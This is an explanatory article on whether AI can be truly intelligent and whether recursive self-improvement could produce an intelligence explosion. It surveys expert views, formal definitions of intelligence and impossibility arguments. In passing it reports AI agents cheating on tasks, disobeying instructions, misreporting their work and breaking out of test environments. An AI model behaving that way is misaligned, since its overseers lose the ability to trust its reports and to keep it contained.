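# Can AI Be Truly Intelligent, and Could It Improve Itself Explosively? The Range of Expert Views

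## The two questions and the range of answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that require intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving a theorem. Experts disagree about whether such machines are intelligent, or ever could be. They also disagree about whether AI could become so good at improving AI that years of progress would take months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

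The two disputes often come up together, as they did in May 2026. On 19 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which machines begin to speed up their own development. Albergotti's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (2026) reports that Hassabis uses the word more loosely, for "the era that we're in". The same month Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind today's AI, denied that current large language models, the text-predicting systems that run ChatGPT and its rivals, are intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that he based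 this on a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". On this view, intelligence is the ability to solve a new problem without prior training, rather than stored knowledge or practised skill.

The two remarks are less opposed than they sound, given what each man said elsewhere. At Davos in January, Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). AGI is AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, and Hassabis requires it to have all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. So neither man thinks that present systems have reached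 human-level intelligence, but they disagree about how to get there. LeCun said at the same meeting that language models will never do it, while Hassabis told Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He also admitted that the "foothills" wording was "a little bit provocative", and said he chose it to push governments and economists to prepare.

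### The machines in question

Most of the argument concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers start by cutting an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares that guess with the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly so that the right token would have had a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the average of

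−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it after seeing the tokens before it. If the network gave the right token a probability of one in four, the penalty is about 1.39 (in natural logarithms). At one in two it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. The program repeats this over a body of text so large that a person would need some 400,000 years to read it, by an estimate LeCun gave to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*.

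After this stage, a network can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, link recent progress in mathematics and coding to this method, because in both fields a computer can quickly check whether an answer works. They are less sure how well it will work in a field like biology, where feedback is slow and noisy.

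When someone uses the finished model, it produces one token, adds that token to the text, and goes on to the next. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many such steps. A surrounding program, called the harness, passes the model's instructions to tools such as a code runner or a web browser, then adds the results to the text so the model can use them in its next step. At the May conference, Google showed an agent product that had built a computer operating system for less than $1,000. Albergotti estimates that teams of engineers would need months to do the same job by hand.

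All of this takes compute, the field's word for computing power. A laboratory needs compute to train models, run them and test research ideas, and a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. Better methods can let a laboratory do more with the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of training compute. If it can reach with 50 units the capability that used to take 100, efficiency has doubled. Chan and colleagues single out this kind of advance because it can quickly contribute to further research. A laboratory can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

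Researchers mostly compare models' capabilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but they can mislead. For example, a model may write code that passes a benchmark's tests but that the software's maintainers would still reject.

As of December 2026, AI agents complete research and programming tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. They write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and they have solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They also cheat on tasks, disobey instructions and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6, failed some debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can solve. In August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing centres, according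 to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

### Why the answers are independent

Whether AI is intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Some experts look only at what a system can do. Others require understanding, which means grasping what symbols are about rather than just handling them correctly. Yann LeCun warns against judging by fluency. In a lecture at Brown University, he said that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

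The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. In 1965, as Salvaggio recalls in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The process of AI building better AI is now called recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". Recursive self-improvement would not necessarily be explosive, since AI could build its successors at a steady or slowing pace. Chan and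 colleagues speak of an explosion only when AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

Good's definition concerns performance, not understanding. Suppose a program tries millions of changes to a training method and keeps those that produce a stronger model. If the stronger model then runs the search better, each improvement helps produce the next, whether or not any part of the system understands what a training method is. A person can therefore deny that machines understand anything and still expect their capabilities to grow explosively.

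Someone could just as consistently believe that AI can be truly intelligent and still expect slow progress. Human researchers are intelligent, yet computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more of them to maintain the same rate of progress. AI researchers might face the same problem, or run short of something intelligence can't supply, such as compute. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Wu, based on limited data. It found that if the experiments needed to improve software require more and more compute as the largest models grow, software improvements alone could not cause an explosion, however capable the automated researchers were.

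Whether the two questions are independent depends on how intelligence is defined. Someone who denies that machines *understand* can still expect them to improve quickly or slowly. LeCun instead doubts that language models can solve problems they weren't trained on. Research consists largely of such problems, so his doubt about their intelligence is also a reason to doubt that they could do research by themselves.

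The grid below lists a representative for each combination of answers. Its rows concern current systems, except that Whitfill and Wu's case starts from AI that can already do a researcher's work.

| | Runaway improvement | No runaway improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligent** | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | The economics of bottlenecks, as in Whitfill and Wu's analysis |
| **Not intelligent, or not yet** | Demis Hassabis | Yann LeCun |

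Altman and LeCun both fit their cells well. Altman has said that AI is beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans combined, and in July 2026 he said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Asked in February about superintelligence in the near term, LeCun answered "Possibly not in mine". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) treats this remark as a challenge to claims that superintelligence is near.

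The other two fits are looser. Whitfill and Wu's result is conditional, and nobody yet knows whether the condition holds. Hassabis denies that AI has reached the human level, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's. He expects AGI to bring "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", but this forecast of fast social upheaval does not commit him to a loop of self-improvement that keeps accelerating. In May he saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive. Some experts fit neither row. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that month that he would probably have called today's systems AGI had he seen them seven years earlier, but that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

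Three of the four representatives also have a financial or professional stake in the answer. Altman and Hassabis have run laboratories that sell language models, and LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build the alternative. Their stake doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to judge them by their arguments more than by their confidence.

### Five positions

The grid leaves out one distinction, between what AI is now and what it could become. With that added, the main views come to five:

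- Machine intelligence is impossible in principle. However well a computer performs, it will lack something that intelligence requires, and better engineering will not supply it.
- Machine intelligence is possible, but not with today's methods. LeCun holds that language models are a dead end on this road and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves; Hassabis holds a milder version, on which today's systems need a few additions.
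- Machine intelligence is already here. Elon Musk, the owner of a rival laboratory, says that AI is "already superhuman at many things", and others point to the range of work that current models can do.
- AI is improving itself, but bottlenecks will hold the pace down. Progress may continue and even quicken for a while, until it runs into limits on compute, data or time, or into tasks that only people can do.
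- AI is heading for an explosion. Once AI does the research, each generation will enlarge and speed up the workforce that builds the next, quickly enough to outrun the limits.

The first three views are competing answers to the question about intelligence, and the last two to the question about pace, so a person can hold one from each group. For example, a philosopher who thinks machines can't understand anything may still fear an intelligence explosion, and an engineer who thinks AGI has arrived may expect the time it takes to build power stations to limit its progress for the next twenty years.

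Believers in an explosion differ in how strong a claim they make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would "probably" compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues say only that an explosion is possible and that the evidence so far is preliminary and mixed. Their argument is based on how many researchers AI could add. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs similar to today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

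That paper drew attention largely because of who signed it. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic among its authors, and notes that they consider an explosion far from certain. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, remains the exception. Three days after the paper came out, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him as not worried "at all" that AI might wipe out humanity. He blamed the year's incidents of agents breaking out of their test environments on bad design by the people who ran them.

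## Definitions of intelligence and how they rank the same system

Altman and LeCun disagree partly about what language models can do and partly about what "intelligent" means. More evidence about the models will not settle the disagreement about meaning. Most people in the debate use "intelligence" in one of four senses.

### Four definitions

The best known of the four is strictly a substitute for a definition. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, because determining the meaning of "think" from common usage would amount to "a Gallup poll". A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine passes. On the usual reading, passing is enough to show intelligence, but failing doesn't show its absence,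 since an intelligent machine might fail only because its style revealed that it was a machine.

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a number. They compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula puts that into mathematics:

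Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks the next action from the history so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action, so it could be a game, a maze or a market. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

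Some such weighting is unavoidable because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. With these weights, agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average.

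The formula has well-known problems. No program can compute K, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward". The ranking of two agents can also change with the programming language used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

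For the software engineer François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, performance is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or with more training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)].

The tasks come from a chosen range, such as the things people can learn to do. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value one places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, p(C) is its probability, and the sum runs over all such courses. The fraction at the end does most of the work. Chollet measures its three terms against the shortest program that solves the task:

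- P, for priors, is the share of that program which the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, adds up the relevant and new information that training offers at each step. A slow learner runs up a larger total.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

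Other things equal, a system that reaches the same skill from half the priors and experience scores twice as high.

A small example shows why Chollet includes generalization difficulty (GD) in his formula. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past data can therefore fail on new data, which is also a reason to be wary of relying on Occam's razor. LeCun's line that intelligence is what you do when you don't know expresses much the same idea as Chollet's formula.

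Chollet does not offer this as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already objected to definitions that mention limited resources. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it *more* intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards fast learning but, unlike Chollet's, does not deduct for what an agent knew at the start.

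The fourth family of definitions requires a system to know what its words mean. Its usual source is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which contains a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but understands no Chinese. This family has no formula. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters only to the extent that it affects performance, and that it is hard even to define if it has no measurable effect.

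### Four hard cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any thought. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and store those in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge answers, it picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. The machine could chat sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster" because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them.

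Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe, by a rough estimate that Block accepts for the sake of argument. He answers that a conceivable counterexample is enough, since a definition has to hold in every conceivable case. Someone might amend the definition to exclude machines that need absurd amounts of memory, but this would concede his point that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. Block doesn't require machines to work like brains, and in his view even Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent. He rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies.

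Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic lookup table could count as intelligent, which Block finds absurd. If an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses such a table. But their formula covers far more than conversation, so a table of conversations alone ought to score low. Block also describes a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds, which would score about as well as a person. On Chollet's definition, both the table and the robot score near zero because they contain the whole solution from the start, which leaves nothing to generalise.

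The definitions disagree less about a chess program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can't converse, so Turing's test doesn't apply to it. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple agent that keeps statistics on which actions have worked. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player but Deep Blue would be useless. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers, and holds that such a program has no more of it than the paper on which someone writes a proof.

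A young child knows little but learns fast. A judge in Turing's game could easily tell the child from an adult. Legg and Hutter discuss whether a child is as intelligent as an adult and conclude that intelligence depends on adapting as quickly as the problem allows. They admit, though, that they don't know how high any human would score on their formula, because much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Chollet's definition favours the child because it learns from little data and starts with only a few innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. Under the fourth definition, a child is clearly intelligent once it understands some words.

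Current language model agents are the contested case. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "decisively passed" the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. An agent built on such a model very probably outranks Deep Blue on the Legg and Hutter formula because it can attempt many more kinds of task, but nobody can compute the agent's score.

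Chollet's formula is harder to apply. A model's enormous training text counts as experience if the system being tested is the untrained network, and as prior knowledge if it is the finished model. Either way, the text goes into the denominator, but only to the extent that it is relevant to the task. When a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, its training text can't have contained the proof, but it may have contained most of the methods, and it is hard to determine how much of the solution was already there. Chollet designed his ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, to keep stored knowledge from deciding the result.

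In the table, the last column shows whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts about the system.

| Case | Passing for a person | Reward across environments | Efficient learning | Knowing what words mean | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | Yes | Low for conversation alone, high for the robot | Near zero | No | Definition |
| Chess program | No verdict | Very low | Near zero | No | Hardly any |
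| Young child | Probably fails, which proves nothing | Unknown | High | Yes | Mostly definition |
| Language model agent | Yes, with many judges | Probably well above the chess program | Disputed | Disputed | Facts about learning; definition of meaning |

In *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer argues that the burden of proof is on those who deny that AI is intelligent, and that they should produce an experiment in which people succeed and machines fail. That is a fair demand on anyone who defines intelligence by performance. But it assumes the point in dispute with Block and Searle, who hold that a machine could match a person's behaviour and still lack intelligence. They still have to say what other evidence could reveal the difference if it never shows in behaviour.

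### Whether it matters what intelligence really is

William Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) defends Turing's decision to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test decided by a judge. The judge has only the system's output to go on, and people judge each other the same way, without inspecting anyone's neurons. The verdict also depends on the judge, as a cook's score in a television contest depends on whether the judge likes blue cheese, and Rapaport thinks neither case has an independent gold standard. The public already treats language models as intelligent and acts on what they produce, which can mislead people whatever intelligence turns out to be. When Rapaport searched for the actor David Alan Grier, for example, Google's AI summary merged the actor with a professor of the same name. Rapaport concludes that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether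 we take a system to have it.

Block had raised the best objection 45 years earlier. People are easy to fool, and it would be odd if a machine's ability to think depended on how gullible its judges were. Eliza, a 1966 chatbot with about 200 lines of code, picked out keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

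Rapaport partly addresses this. He separates "credulous" judges from "incredulous" ones, who probe the system with a demanding idea of intelligence in mind, and he lists 18 things an incredulous judge might look for, including planning, concern for truth and a model of the world. He thinks current models lack many of them and advises judges to err on the side of incredulity. He warns that the list may date quickly, and his claim that models only react and cannot carry out plans of their own already fits poorly with agents that work towards a goal for hours. But his advice to judges makes sense only if they can be wrong, which implies that there is a fact about whether a system is intelligent.

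Rapaport could answer that the careful judges are assessing whether a system is trustworthy. Its inner workings would still matter, because they help predict what it will do outside the test. Block's machine has no replies after the first hour, and no transcript of that hour would reveal this. Rapaport's argument therefore works better for assessing the social effects of AI than for deciding whether to trust a system with an unfamiliar problem.

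### Moving goalposts

Defenders of machine intelligence often complain that sceptics change the definition every time a machine meets it. Chess was seen as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue won, and then it counted for much less. Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test barely made the news. According to the magazine, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation is that people dismiss each ability machines acquire as merely mechanical, to keep humanity special.

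Chollet has a different explanation. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. In people, skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence. In the 1970s the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed what the game demands of human players, including planning and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities. Deep Blue showed that it didn't. On this account, people gave up chess as a test because it had stopped working, but they didn't change what they wanted to test for. Legg and Hutter draw the same distinction for randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all, so it is better to keep the definition and improve the tests.

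Block answered the same complaint with a story. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but it turns out that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Someone who called Jones a genius and then takes it back has not changed the meaning of "genius".

Replacing a test is legitimate when one can point to a shortcut that the old test allowed, but not when the only objection is that a machine passed it. It is useful to check the new standard against people. Critics often cite the stupid mistakes that language models make, but Meyer recalls that Voltaire ridiculed the idea that fossils were the remains of ancient animals. A standard that such mistakes would disqualify him from meeting is too strict. It also helps to commit to a standard in advance, as Chollet did by publishing a benchmark along with his formula. The same rule applies to those who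 define intelligence by behaviour. Block complains that they would have to add an ad hoc clause for each new counterexample.

Changing the definition itself can also be reasonable if it is needed for a new purpose. But a system that met the old definition still meets it, and anyone who switches definitions should say so.

Sometimes a contract depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it only by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft held certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

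## Arguments that no machine could ever match human intelligence

Some philosophers and scientists argue that no machine, however it works, could match human intelligence. They go further than Searle, who grants that a machine might do everything people do and denies only that it would understand any of it. Four of their arguments are worth examining premise by premise, because those that fail do so at different points.

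### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no fixed set of rules yields all the truths of arithmetic. A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, so precise that a program could check every step. Gödel considered any such system, F, that covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. He showed how to write a statement G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly when F cannot prove G. If F could prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to denying G, so F would contradict itself. F therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

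The philosopher John Lucas concluded in 1961 that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989):

1. If a machine could match a human mathematician, there would be a formal system F whose theorems are exactly the arithmetical statements that the mathematician can establish.
2. The mathematician can know that F is consistent.
3. If F is consistent, its statement G is true but has no proof in F.
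4. The mathematician can therefore establish G, which F cannot. So the machine did not match the mathematician, and the same goes for any other machine.

The problem is premise 2. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F here is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. Nobody has such a description, and even someone who had one could not be sure that it was consistent. Experts have misjudged far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

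Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that the argument concerns what they could establish in principle. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he also tried to avoid having to inspect F. If mathematicians know that their methods are sound, and suppose that those methods amount to F, they can conclude that F is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers answered that assuming we know our own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. He held that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that humans can never solve.

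The argument implies only that a machine cannot prove the G of its own system. The machine can add "F is consistent" as an axiom and prove G from that, but it then runs on a new system with a new G. Machine proofs of hard theorems therefore don't refute the formal point. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in each of eight trials. The agent used ordinary mathematical steps, which Gödel's theorem allows. Still, such results make it harder to hold Penrose's broader view that mathematical discovery needs an insight no computation could supply.

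### Knowledge that nobody can write down

From the 1960s on, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people rely in ordinary life on know-how that they pick up by having a body, a childhood and a culture, and that they can't put most of it into words. This know-how is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Most cyclists, for example, couldn't state the rules for staying upright.

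The computer scientist Peter Denning has renewed the argument in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). His publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning can't capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. The argument that he and Dreyfus share goes roughly like this:

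1. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge.
2. Nobody can put tacit knowledge into words or other symbols.
3. A machine can use only the knowledge that someone has put into symbols for it.
4. So no machine can have human-level intelligence.

The argument has held up well for one approach to building machines, which is to write down common sense as a database of facts. Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to do this, in the 1980s. After 40 years it held 25 million entries, but Denning notes that even these did not give expert systems enough common sense to be experts.

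Premise 3 is false of neural networks. Nobody can write down how to recognise a friend's face, but developers can train a network on labelled photographs, and it learns the skill without anyone stating a rule. Kambhampati (2021) recalls in *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* that Geoffrey Hinton jokingly calls the older method, in which people give the computer its knowledge, "Intelligent Design". In a 2005 paper excerpted in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, Kurt Fenstermacher made the more general point that knowledge people can't explain may still have a formal representation.

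Denning concedes much of this when he predicts that neural networks will form a tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't be able to read. If so, tacit knowledge can exist in a computer's memory, and the claim must be that the machine's version will always fall short of ours. His violin example doesn't establish that. He argues that a robot imitating a virtuoso could not grasp how the musician feels, but this concerns what the robot experiences, not how well it plays. Dreyfus made a better version of the argument in the 1990s, when he said that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. Experiments can bear on that claim because it is about performance.

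Read strictly, the argument implies that machines can't do anything that people know how to do but can't explain, such as noticing sarcasm or judging when to be tactful. Language models now do many of these things, though unevenly. Programming is a fair test because experienced programmers can't fully explain how they find a bug. AI agents already write most of the code at the companies that develop them. These successes, unlike the proofs in Penrose's case, count against the argument because they contradict one of its premises. They are weaker evidence about bodily skills, which leave few traces in text.

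Denning considers AI dangerous despite the limits he sees in it. He expects networks of AI agents to develop an intelligence that stays below the human level but can still cause severe problems, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines. He also warns that if machines can't pick up what people leave unsaid, it may be impossible to align them reliably with human intentions. This part of his case doesn't depend on the impossibility argument, because an agent that misses an unstated condition can do damage even if a later machine would understand it.

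### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith are calmer. The subtitle of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), promises "artificial intelligence without fear". Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, calls theirs perhaps "the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". In outline:

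1. A computer can only run mathematical models. To have human-level intelligence, it would need an adequate model of the system that produces such intelligence in people.
2. That system, the human organism in its surroundings, is a complex system.
3. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no machine can have human-level intelligence.

A complex system, in the sense used here, draws in energy, doesn't settle into equilibrium, changes its own parts and boundaries, and behaves differently in different contexts. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely most on a further property, which is that such systems are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic system, the average from following one case for a long time can differ from the average across a great many cases at once,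 whereas in an ergodic system the two are the same.

They borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to illustrate this. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a decline of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

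Training lowers a model's average error on past data, but this helps predict its future errors only if the future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing, so no sample of them is ever adequate. If so, a model has no guarantee of success in new situations, though it may still succeed. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such processes "without any preparation". As materialists, they can't attribute this ability to anything beyond physics.

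Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no mathematics could ever model complex systems is hard to prove. According to University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith thinks it would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. In his view, the book asserts that nobody could ever model complex systems but supports only the weaker claim that nobody now knows how. Landgrebe and Smith now say that their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle, but they argue that nobody could obtain the equations and the starting conditions, which would include the quantum state of roughly 10^26 particles.

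Even if they are right about that, the argument still needs premise 1, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the system behind it, and this looks like the weakest part. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, argues that it may be impossible to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but a model can still produce storms that behave as hurricanes in general do. Copying one person's brain is like predicting the particular storm, whereas building AGI requires only some system with human-level intelligence, which need not resemble anyone in particular or even be as complex as a human being. Rapaport adds that human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to get within it. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need a mathematical proof of safety to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

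Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even a machine that didn't copy people would need adequate models of the world to cope with its complexity. Simon doubts that people cope in this sense, since the best tools anyone has for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If imperfect models aren't good enough for coping, people don't cope either, and if they are, a machine can use them too.

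Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines can't hold open-ended conversations or adapt spontaneously to new situations. Their claim about conversation now looks weak. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation, but Rapaport observed in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded that way. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The Erdős result is evidence against this, since developers had released the model before any disproof was public and the trials ran without web search. The two could fairly answer that mathematics has fixed rules, whereas their argument concerns settings that keep changing, but then their prediction was too broad.

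Landgrebe and Smith also discount the benchmark scores that others cite against them. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and signs that models had seen some solutions in training. That exposure may have raised scores, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct answers, which lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is impossible.

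### A proof about learning from data

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors make a fourth argument, in which they accept nearly everything that the other arguments deny. They agree that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle carry it out. But they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly find the right program by machine learning, because the problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any fixed power of its size.

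van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour, without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm A, within a given limit on program length, such that

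Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, encoded in n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is human-like. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that isn't negligible.

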